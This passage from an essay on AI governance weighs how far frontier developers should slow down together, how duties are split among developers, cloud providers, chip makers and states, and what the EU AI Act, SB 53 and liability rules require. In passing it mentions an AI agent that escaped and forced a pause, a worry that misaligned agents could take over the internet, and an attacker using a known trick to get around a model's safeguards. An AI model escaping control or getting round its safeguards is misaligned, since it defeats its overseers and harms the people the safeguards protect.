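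In the second version, Ash still loses badly by slowing down alone, but if Elm slows down, Ash prefers to slow down too, because 10 is better than 8. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Ash should slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that Elm will. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could be enough to get both firms to slow down in the second game, though it would do little in the first.

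The two games differ only in how much each developer expects to lose from a disaster. Most of the people a disaster would hurt are third parties, whose losses don't appear in a company's accounts unless they sue. So a developer that gave those losses proper weight could be in the second game, even if counting only its shareholders' money would put it in the first.

It is hard to tell which game the real developers are playing. Their chief executives say they would slow down if others did, but a company in the first game would also say so, because it does best when its rivals slow down and it doesn't. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman say the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was responding to a danger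 from its own models, so the pause doesn't show how long it would hold back for the sake of the whole industry.

More developers make agreement harder. If five must all comply and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is 59%. American developers together can't protect everyone either. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep up their pace, a complete halt in the United States would stop the frontier from advancing for about eight months. That time could be valuable, but American developers are jointly able to slow the frontier only while their lead lasts.

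### Can several companies have a duty together?

Suppose the child in the pond is trapped under a capsized boat that takes three people to lift, and three strangers stand on the bank. None of them can lift the boat alone, so none can have a duty to do so. Yet if they all walk away, something has gone badly wrong, and it isn't obvious who failed to do what.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins discusses such cases in *Group Duties* (2019). She argues that a group can have a duty only if its members are united by a procedure for making decisions as a group, and she calls such a group a collective. A company or a state qualifies. Environmentalists do not, because they share an aim but have no such procedure, and neither do the world's rich, who may not even share an aim. Collins reasons that a duty must be able to guide the decisions of whoever has it, and the rich do not make decisions as a group.

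Collins thinks that when a group can't have a duty, its members can still have duties to coordinate. Each stranger on the bank should call to the others, show that she is willing to lift, and take hold of the boat when they do. Sometimes the members should also set up a collective that can take on the duty. On this view, frontier developers as a group have no duty to slow down, but each of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, has a duty to seek an arrangement under which they would.

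Anne Schwenkenbecher disagrees in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), arguing that people can hold an obligation jointly without forming a new agent. Each of the three strangers can ask "what should we do?", see that they should lift the boat together, and work out her own part from that.

Schwenkenbecher's view better explains the child's complaint. If the strangers walk away, she can complain that they left her to drown, not merely that each of them neglected to organise. Collins's objection is stronger when the group is huge. A hundred million rich people can't easily reason together about what "we" should do, since most of them will never learn what the others have decided. But there are only a few frontier developers, and if any unorganised group can hold a duty jointly, they can, because their leaders know one another, read one another's essays and employ one another's former staff.

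The disagreement has little effect on what Anthropic or OpenAI should do now. Schwenkenbecher doesn't expect anyone to attempt a joint task when nobody else will help, and Collins doesn't excuse anyone just because the others aren't acting. Both would condemn a developer that says it would slow down if others did but does nothing to find out whether they would.

### What one developer owes

A developer can start by making a *conditional commitment*, a promise to slow down if certain others do. But if two developers, Ash and Elm, each promise to slow down only after the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. Treaties often avoid this problem by coming into force only when enough countries have ratified them. Developers could likewise sign a shared text that takes effect on a fixed date once every company named in it has signed. Ash would then risk very little by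 signing first.

Under a policy OpenAI adopted in 2025, it may relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews reports that OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rest of the industry. These limits are sensible, but the clause still lets the least careful developer weaken other developers' standards. A promise to tighten safeguards when rivals tighten theirs would instead give careful developers more influence.

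Anthropic's February decision not to promise to pause alone is reasonable where a pause would only let a rival take the lead. But a firm should not make a pause conditional on its rivals when the danger is that its own model will escape or help someone make a weapon, because nothing a competitor does makes that danger acceptable.

Conditional commitments carry a legal risk in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A safety motive may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption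 but welcomed guidance from regulators. A developer that wants to coordinate should therefore ask for that guidance now and make its offers in public, because private deals would be harder to defend and harder for outsiders to trust.

Promises also need *verification*. In the assurance game, Ash has to be more than two-thirds sure that Elm will slow down, and a press release from Elm won't make Ash that sure. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see unannounced training runs. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which is a good choice because doing so provides useful information even if no other company does the same.

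OpenAI prefers a numerical limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's proposal to base limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. Any developer can compute perplexity with few resources. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers could also meet the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. A limit based on perplexity might then slow only the progress that perplexity measures.

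If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect verification isn't enough, because Ash will race even when it is certain that Elm has slowed down. A binding rule can remove the incentive to race. In the first version of the game, a developer never gains more than 4 by racing, so a fine of 5 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other did. Each developer therefore has a responsibility to support such a rule, and at the very least shouldn't lobby against one while publicly calling for restraint.

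Sacks's charge of regulatory capture deserves an answer, because rules often favour the companies that help write them. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. A rule that applies only to the largest developers avoids most of this problem. A waiting period hurts the developer with the strongest model most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. If Anthropic is ahead, that part of Amodei's plan would hurt it more than most of its competitors. Compulsory audits are a more likely way for a big company to burden small ones.

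Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under Republican control of Congress, but Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Congress may then test the companies' stated support for regulation, which can be judged by what their lobbyists ask for.

Finally, each developer owes the public *honest warnings*, which it can give without other firms' cooperation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the hacking ability that its own policy classes as critical. Outsiders could not have discovered this on their own. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers used such disclosures to argue that coordinated pacing is probably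 the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Honesty also means not exaggerating dangers. A company that sells both AI and protection against AI has commercial reasons to understate some dangers and overstate others. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was right to present this as a worry rather than a forecast, but readers also need to know what evidence would make him worry less.

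### Should a careful developer stay at the frontier?

Amodei defends building frontier AI by arguing that a careful developer can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If Anthropic publishes a safety method, rivals can copy it, and if good researchers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rivals will adopt the practice to compete for staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

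He admits that there is "a real tension here", because a company that is ahead has more influence but also speeds up the field. The strongest objection is that every new leader gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and every developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can cite that influence as a reason to stay at the frontier. If they all do this, they all race, each believing it makes the race safer. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they added another company to the frontier.

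A defender can reply that the argument may be sound for the developer that really is the most careful, even if others wrongly believe it applies to them. If that developer left, its researchers, customers and computing power would mostly go to its rivals, and the race would continue with less attention to safety.

The argument for staying is sound only if a careful developer lowers the risk by influencing others more than it raises the risk by competing with them. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if the careful developer leaves. If it stays, other developers copy its methods, which lowers the chance by 3 percentage points, but competition with it also leaves everyone less time for safety work. If that lost time adds 2 points, staying reduces the risk to 9%, but if it adds 5, staying raises the risk to 12%. Amodei's stories about recruits are some evidence for the first effect but not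 for the size of the second, and nobody has measured either.

Evidence from the summer of 2026 is limited and mixed. In August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. A rival's greater caution could count as a success for the Race to the Top, but OpenAI was responding to its own security failure and to Astra's abilities, and Anthropic, which was supposed to set the example, carried on.

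Amodei's argument supports staying near the frontier better than it supports leading. He notes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. A developer slightly behind the leader could publish its methods and attract good staff, while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. A developer that does lead should be willing to use some of its lead time for safety work, because otherwise the lead doesn't help the people it was supposed to protect.

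It also needs to state in advance what would make it leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unless Anthropic says what evidence would persuade it, outsiders can't tell this promise from a decision never to stop. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. That advice has a similar problem, since a developer whose careful employees all resign will still have its chips.

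### People alive now and people not yet born

Uncontrolled AI could put everyone at risk. Estimates of how likely it is to cause human extinction are personal judgements and vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade, although he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

If Hubinger were right, each person's share of the risk would not be small, so the people at risk would not be diffuse parties even though they include everyone alive. Even a contractualist would then have to accept that each person has a powerful objection to the race, far stronger than that of anyone who swallowed a capsule in the doctor's dilemma. If the true figure is one in a million, each person's objection is weak, and the case for slowing down depends much more on whether we may add the objections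 together.

A slowdown would also harm people alive today. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and some people who are ill now may die before the arrival of a treatment that AI could have found sooner. Suppose a year's delay caused a million such deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who trusts Hubinger's estimate will think a year of safety work could easily achieve that, but if extinction is almost impossible, the delay would cause a million deaths with almost no benefit.

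Future people seem to have an even stronger claim under Goodin's vulnerability principle. They depend on us completely and can't bargain with us, vote or sue. But philosophers disagree about whether we can owe anything to people who don't yet exist.

Derek Parfit made the *non-identity problem* famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Small changes in when people meet and have children change who is born, and a technology that alters jobs and cities will alter almost all of these meetings. Suppose developers race, and a woman born in 2060 lives under AI systems that no human controls. If the developers had slowed down, her parents would probably never have met. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the race made *her* worse off. Some philosophers reply that we can wrong a person without making her worse off, for example by bringing her into existence knowing that others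 will violate her rights.

The other reason concerns people who would never exist. If humanity dies out in 2035, nobody will be born in 2060 to suffer from it. On one view, no future person therefore has a complaint, and extinction is terrible only because of what it does to those who die and to what they cared about. On the opposite view, the loss of every later generation is the worst part and could outweigh everything that happens to people now alive. A special duty is owed to particular people, so it fits the second view badly even if that view is correct. A developer could have a very strong general reason to keep future generations possible without owing this to any particular future person.

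## Dividing responsibility among developers, suppliers, users and states

When someone uses an AI model to do harm, a developer trained the model, a cloud provider ran it, a chip designer sold the hardware, and a state allowed all of this. Each might have prevented the harm, and each can say that someone else was better placed to do so.

The political philosopher David Miller compares situations like this to a man collapsing in the street. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (2007), he cites studies in which the man was more likely to get help if one person was passing than if six were, and suggests that this is partly because nobody in particular would be to blame if he died. Miller thinks the problem can be solved if someone with authority, such as a police officer, tells each bystander what to do, or if the bystanders share a norm that singles one of them out.

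### Miller's six connections

Miller's connection theory describes such norms. He first set it out in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) and developed it in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* treats it and Young's social connection model as the two most influential ways of dividing such work. Young asks who takes part in an unjust process, while Miller considers people whom it would be wrong to leave in their condition and asks who has *remedial responsibility*, a special responsibility to put things right.

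He identifies six connections that can give someone this responsibility, three of which sound alike. An agent is morally responsible for harm if it was at fault. *Responsibility and Climate-induced Displacement* (Draper 2018) explains that an agent has outcome responsibility if a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen the result, even if the agent did nothing wrong. A baker who opens a better shop across the road is responsible in this sense for her rival's lost sales. Causal responsibility doesn't require the result to be foreseeable. A driver whose wheel flicks a stone through a window has caused the damage, though nobody could have predicted it.

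Miller was writing about nations and poverty, but his theory also works for companies. Suppose a man in another country uses an AI model to help write software that locks the computers of a chain of dialysis clinics, and he demands a ransom. Nine hundred patients can't get treatment and will be in danger within days. The developer had known for a month about the trick he used to get around its safeguards but hadn't blocked it. A cloud provider runs the model and rents the man the server that controls the attack. A chip designer sold the provider its chips three years ago. A regulator was supposed to inspect the clinics' security every year but had missed the last two inspections.

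| Connection | Who has it in this case |
|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | The user above all, then the developer and the regulator for carelessness |
| Outcome responsibility | The user, and probably the developer, since it knew about the trick |
| Causal responsibility | The user, the developer, the cloud provider and the chip designer |
| Benefit | The user if the clinics pay, and the three companies to a small extent |
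| Capacity | The user, who can unlock the computers; the cloud provider, which can cut off his server; the developer, which can fix its safeguards; the regulator, which can find other hospitals |
| Community | The regulator, which acts for the patients' own country |

Miller's view, as described in The Broker's *Humanitarian intervention the elephant in the room*, is that we should look for the strongest connection in the particular case. The user has almost every connection, so he should unlock the computers if the police can find him, but he is abroad and won't answer.

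Among the others, responsibility depends on the job to be done. The cloud provider should cut off the server tonight, although it did nothing wrong, because it can do so fastest. The regulator should find dialysis machines elsewhere. The developer should fix its safeguards and, since it was careless, pay much of the cost. The chip designer is causally connected to the disaster but can do nothing for these patients. It is fairly clear who should do each job, even though all five would argue about who is responsible for the whole disaster.

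### No rule for weighing the connections

The answers are less clear when two connections assign the same job to different parties. Suppose the cloud provider's engineers could restore the clinics' records in 12 hours at a cost of $2 million, while the developer, which is at fault, would need four days. The provider has the greater capacity to help, but the developer caused the problem. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller's admission that "there is no algorithm" for such conflicts and that we have to rely on intuition about which connection matters more. The theory therefore seems to offer little guidance in hard cases, which a company's lawyers would contest.

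Miller replies that the justification rests mainly on the victims' need. Leaving them without help is intolerable, so somebody has to act, and the connections only help us choose whom to ask. This is a good answer in an emergency, when choosing a reasonable helper quickly matters more than choosing the ideal one, but a poor one two years later, when the companies are disputing the bill and each has intuitions that favor its own side.

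*Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks 2011) proposes repairing the theory with a two-stage procedure. *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah 2017) develops one such procedure, in which we first find everyone able to help and only then weigh their other connections. It makes no sense to assign a job to someone who can't do it, however guilty they are. In the dialysis case, the first stage rules out the chip designer, and the developer too if the patients can't wait four days.

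The party most able to remedy a harm can act first even if someone else pays. The cloud provider can restore the records tonight and bill the developer, just as a drug's only producer can supply it and ask governments to cover the cost. Separating action from payment addresses the concern that putting capacity first excuses whoever caused the harm. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objected to Miller's original theory on similar grounds, because a state that caused suffering might not have to remedy it.

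*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes Miller as saying that capacity combines how effective someone would be at helping with how great a burden helping would be for them. The strongest swimmer on a beach, for example, may also be the most frightened of the water. Ballivian replies that fear reduces a swimmer's capacity only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed, and that the burden is a separate matter. That seems right, and the distinction is useful for companies. If cutting off an attacker's server would also disconnect 3,000 innocent customers, the cloud provider has a reason to look for a narrower method, but it still has the capacity to act.

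Shares of causation and benefit are often much harder to establish than capacity. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki, 2024) argues that it is almost impossible to separate one agent's contribution to the world economy from everyone else's. The share is easier to estimate for a single misuse. If the attacker used a $30,000 chip for 20 hours of its three-year working life, his crime accounts for about $23 of the chip's price. That is too little to make the chip designer responsible for the patients, though the answer could be different for thousands of such crimes.

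Relying on capacity also gives the most work to whoever prepared best. Miller concedes that under such norms, some states would have to act far more often than others. Likewise, a cloud provider with an excellent emergency team would handle every attack, while its rivals saved money by not having one. Companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the costs. Without such an agreement, the result could be the "protection gap" Miller warns of, in which victims are entitled to protection but everyone who could provide it may reasonably refuse because the burden would be too great.

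### What 272 experts think

A norm works only if people accept it. To find out what AI specialists accept, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

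The study covered 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment, AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. They scored how responsible seven kinds of party were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most of them. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it scored only 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people lack "the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Young, who thought that victims share responsibility for changing an unjust process, would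 probably have assigned them more responsibility.

The result for infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, is less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe their responsibility as "comparatively low" in one passage and as moderate to high across many risks in another. Both descriptions could be true if many of the scores were around 3. The category is also very broad, covering both companies that sell training data and companies that can switch off a data centre. The experts agreed more about vulnerability, giving these providers a median of 2 on most risks. A company with little to lose from a disaster has less reason to prevent one, so low vulnerability is an argument for giving these providers legal duties.

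Responsibility seems to depend on control over the feature that makes a model dangerous, and developers usually have the most control. Some experts argued that the parties furthest "upstream" are the most responsible because they can prevent harm before it spreads. This is a good reason to hold developers more responsible than users, but it would also make chip designers more responsible than developers, even though chip designers cannot fix a model's safeguards.

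This agreement among experts is better evidence of what companies can do than of what they morally ought to do. Experts know better than most people whether a developer can make a model refuse to help with a weapon, so if they agree that it can, that is good evidence. But they have no similar authority on whether the developer must do so at its own expense. Similarly, cardiologists can tell us who is able to perform a heart operation, but their agreement about who should pay for it would not settle that question.

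The study can't separate these questions because it defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. One expert might rate a developer's responsibility as 5 because the developer can fix a problem, while another might give the same rating because the developer caused it. These experts would disagree about a developer that caused a problem it can't fix. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the three elements separately. They call the remaining disagreement about responsibility "largely normative", meaning that more data won't resolve it.

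The choice of experts also matters. Some volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Only experts were eligible, although a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital depends on a foreign model has as much right to a view on what its developer owes her.

Still, the ratings help rebut a developer that says its users bear all the responsibility, because hardly any specialists seem to agree. But developers and governments both received top scores, and each could treat the other's score as a reason to wait. A law can prevent this by assigning the tasks, as the police officer does in Miller's street example.

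### The special responsibility of dominant firms

European competition law has tied duties to a company's position for decades. In *Michelin v Commission* (1983), the tyre maker's Dutch subsidiary had 57% to 65% of the market for new replacement tyres for lorries and buses, while its main rivals each had 4% to 8%. It gave dealers discounts for meeting annual sales targets but didn't fully explain them in writing. Near the end of the year, a dealer who bought a few tyres from someone else could lose a great deal. The European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm, however it became dominant, has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct damage competition. A small tyre maker could lawfully have offered the same discounts.

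Like the man who happens to have a rope, Michelin had extra duties because of what its choices could do to others, not because the Court treated dominance as a fault. These were mostly duties not to harm competition. The law is much more reluctant to make a dominant firm help anyone. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court said the rival would have to share it only if, among other things, the network was indispensable. It wasn't, because newspapers could also be delivered by post or sold in shops and kiosks. That test is close to sole capacity. In 2025 the Court relaxed the test for digital platforms that a dominant firm had built for others to use, which resembles the idea that you owe people more if you invite them to rely on you.

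Competition law can also stop a dominant firm from acting on safety concerns. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns said it had kept rival nails out of its guns because they were unsafe. The court replied that Britain had authorities to enforce product safety, and that a dominant company shouldn't take it upon itself to eliminate products it considered dangerous. If Nvidia refused to supply a European cloud company that wouldn't run its location check, the company could complain that Nvidia was abusing its market power, and Nvidia would have to justify the refusal. Nvidia would be in a much stronger position if a law required the check, so a supplier that wants to use its leverage for safety has a reason to welcome regulation.

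### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Newer laws tie safety duties to a developer's position at the frontier. The EU AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models. Both use the number of calculations in a model's training to decide which models are covered.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
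|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Further test | The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model should be exempt | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
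| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act would not change the duties for systemic-risk models. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order can't repeal SB 53.

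The EU's duties do more to protect third parties, because they require a developer to reduce the risks it finds. SB 53 mostly makes developers say what they will do and report what goes wrong. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, but only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the attack on the dialysis clinics killed three patients and caused $40 million in damage, it would fall well below that threshold. The patients' families would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where the duty to protect people from someone else's crime is uncertain.

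Both laws say little about compute suppliers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required suppliers to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and to be able to shut down those customers' work. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

### Is training compute a good measure of the power to protect?

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before finishing the model. A developer with 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about two weeks and California's in just under five months, so it would have time to prepare.

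But compute is at best a proxy for a model's capability. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that earlier thresholds missed some "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to training after the main run. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later training. Ball also expects fixed thresholds to catch more and more small companies as today's frontier becomes ordinary.

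Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to develop today, and the compute needed falls fivefold each year. In a year it would take 6 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold, and in three years 2.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU's. A large model that can't hack anything would still be covered. The European Commission's power to add smaller models is therefore valuable.

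A developer's power to protect people also depends on what it controls. Two developers might each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. One runs its model on its own servers, so it can watch for attacks and close an attacker's account. The other publishes the files needed to run its model, and from then on it can't do either. Both used the same compute, but after release only the first can help the dialysis patients. The second should therefore do more testing before it publishes.

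A company's compute also does not reflect what it knows. OpenAI was in a position to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar because its staff had read her messages, and a much smaller chatbot company would have been too if its staff had read them. Anthropic's list of unpatched flaws would be just as dangerous if a small security firm had compiled it.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so a regulator could look at everything a developer does, including its security and its internal use of models it never releases. That is a better approach to the power to protect, though the regulator still has to decide which companies to look at. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to draw up the first list of companies, as long as each company's duties then depend on what it can see and control.

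### Should developers insure everyone else?

Ball also argues against holding developers responsible for too much. He says AI is a foundational technology, on which much economic and intellectual activity will depend. We don't make electricity companies pay for every crime that uses electricity, and if developers had to answer for every misuse of AI, they would in effect be insuring society at large.

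The comparison with electricity companies is fair, but they still have to insulate their cables and cut the power to a burning house. Requiring a company to take precautions is different from making it pay for every harm that occurs when those precautions fail.

Suppose criminals use a developer's model for 200 frauds a year, each costing the victims $5 million. A filter costing $100 million a year would prevent 120 of them and save $600 million. A second filter costing $300 million a year would prevent 10 more and save $50 million. A duty to take reasonable precautions requires the first filter but not the second. The remaining 80 frauds would still cost the victims $400 million, which a developer liable for every harm would also have to pay. When the harm is death, the developer should have to spend much more than this comparison suggests, though not an unlimited amount.

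Full liability gives developers a reason to find precautions that no court or regulator has thought of, and it compensates victims. It would not always ruin the developer. A developer with 100 million subscribers could cover the $400 million by charging each of them $4 more a year.

Ball's objection is stronger for catastrophes. If an attack did $1 trillion of damage, the developer would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing, so liability would not adequately protect or compensate them. The developer might also stop offering useful but risky services, such as finding flaws in hospital software. For harms this large, governments should require precautions and set up a victims' fund that developers and suppliers pay into.

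Ball wants developers to have duties, and he lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including making models resist jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving governments models to test before release. That is close to saying that a firm's duties follow from its position. He proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Those that do would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

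This separates precautions from liability, but it makes victims depend on the certifiers. Several certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it is to require less of developers. Ball includes safeguards against this, but if those safeguards failed, victims would lose both the precautions and the right to sue.

A certificate also covers a developer's general practices, and a developer with good general practices can still be careless about a known danger. In the dialysis case, the developer left a known trick unfixed for a month. It should have to compensate the patients for its share of the harm, even if it held a certificate. If it had promptly fixed every trick it knew of and the attacker had found a new one, it would owe the patients fast help in stopping the attack, but not compensation.
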